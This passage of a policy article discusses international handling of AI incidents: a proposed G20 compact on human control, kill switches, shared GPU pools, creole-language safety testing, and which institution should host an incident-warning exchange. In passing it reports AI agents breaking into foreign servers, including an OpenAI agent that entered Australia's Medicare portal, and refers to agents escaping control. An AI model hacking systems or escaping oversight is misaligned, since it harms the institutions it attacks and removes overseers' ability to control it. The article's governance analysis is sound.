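Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to see the request through. Before the summit, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) called the choice of successor critical, partly because the next secretary-general will have to build on the AI initiatives Guterres announced in July. The paper credits Guterres with much of the UN's progress on AI, which suggests that much of that progress depended on one official's interest.

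A week after Bridgetown, Britain made a further proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

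The G20's advantage over the other groups is that the United States, China, India and the EU all belong to it. The African Union has a seat too, but Barbados does not. Burnham's proposal puts incidents on the agenda more explicitly than the Bridgetown framework does. However, "disclosure" could mean an urgent message to the country under attack or a paragraph in a company's annual report, and the two would need quite different rules. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain may therefore ask other governments to promise disclosure before its own law requires it.

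### What a fair share would consist of

Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Taking part gives a country a chance to make demands. At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She said it should be a condition of the sale.

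A kill switch of this kind would work on models that Barbados buys, but not on an agent that attacks from abroad, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI was using that agent internally, and Australia had no contract to cancel. Compensation would apply to both cases if someone could identify the agent's developer.

Votes give small countries more influence over definitions and budgets than over developers. The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel despite American opposition, but it cannot make an American company hand over a log. Five of the Security Council's 15 members have a veto, and none of the five is African or Latin American.

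Money and computing power are easier to divide. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for training and equipment. Participants at Bridgetown suggested regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Even a small pool can be useful for safety. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 64 chips would cost $1.92 million, or $192,000 per country if ten countries split the bill. Those chips could run large open-weight models for testing, though they would be far too few to train a frontier model.

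Testing in local languages costs even less. A brief that the Scientific Panel published the day before the summit recommends it to find where models fall short or are unsafe, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Suppose a health ministry writes 300 medical questions in English and has them translated into the local creole. Doctors then read the model's answers and find 6 unsafe ones in English and 30 in the creole. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The ministry needed only a few translators, some doctors and an ordinary subscription to find a serious fault, and the developer may not employ anyone who could have noticed it.

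### Does sharing help a country with no developer?

A hospital or bank that receives a warning knows what to look for in its own logs, and a country can use the warning as evidence against a developer that denies responsibility. A country without developers can offer something in return, such as the creole results, which are relevant wherever people use the model in a similar language.

A warning is of little use to a country with nobody to act on it. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them must have none. Even if an emergency desk sent every country the same warning at the same time, they would still fare very differently.

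Small countries could share an incident response team. In a hypothetical case, a team costs $1 million a year and prevents $300,000 of damage a year in each small country it serves. No country would pay for the team alone, but if five split the cost equally, each pays $200,000 and comes out $100,000 ahead. Each would still need a local official with the authority to disconnect a server, because a team in another capital can't order a hospital to take its systems offline.

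Reporting also has drawbacks for these countries. A government that admits an agent got into its tax records reveals that its security is weak, and investors may notice. South Africa's experience with Omicron suggests that agreeing on some protection first would be wise. For example, a desk could pass on what the agent did without naming the country.

### Who should host the exchange

Stokel-Walker reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the UN to take on monitoring AI incidents. Schüür thinks countries should govern AI nationally wherever they can, and regionally or through effective industry self-regulation where that works. That leaves incidents that cross borders, which countries could find and share together instead of each building its own detection system. The UN also works on peace, development and human rights, all of which AI incidents affect.

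The argument for using the UN is strongest for receiving warnings. Nobody knows in advance which country an escaped agent will reach, so the contact list has to include every country, and only the UN comes close to that. The argument is weaker for sending warnings, because most would start with an American company and the US government distrusts the UN's role. That distrust isn't permanent. Stokel-Walker notes that the United States produced the UN's first resolution on AI, and China followed with its own.

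| Possible host | What it already has | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Almost every government | American support, money and speed |
| OECD | An incident monitor, a common definition and a 29-field report form | China, India and nearly all poorer countries |
| Network of government AI institutes | Specialists who test models and know each other | China, most poorer countries and a public warning procedure |
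| Independent non-profit | Freedom to accept reports from anyone | Legal powers, secret information and a secure income |

The OECD has done the most preparatory work, and the United States is a member. The OECD could start collecting reports from governments sooner than any other organization, but Kenyan or Chinese officials would be sending reports to a body in which their countries have no vote. The network of institutes has the right engineers, and Kenya could help it exchange information with WAICO because it belongs to both. However, the institutes mostly test models and would need another organization to alert the operator of a power station.

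A non-profit can avoid most of the diplomacy. For example, MITRE, a non-profit company, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme for software flaws, which security teams around the world rely on. But the US government pays for the programme, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before officials extended it. An AI exchange that depended on one government, or on the developers it reports on, would have the same weakness. A non-profit would also find it hard to persuade an intelligence agency to share anything.

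Different institutions can do different jobs. A non-profit or the OECD could keep the public records, which need consistent editing more than they need a mandate. Urgent warnings require government contacts in every country, so the UN should eventually maintain the list of contacts. Waiting for the UN would be a mistake, because it is unlikely to agree on a new task before its reviews in 2027 and 2028, and agents are breaking into foreign servers now. Singapore's proposed pilot could start with a dozen countries using the OECD's form. To avoid becoming another closed group, it should accept any government that names a contact who answers at night, including China and the members of WAICO, and it should also send warnings to countries that haven't joined.
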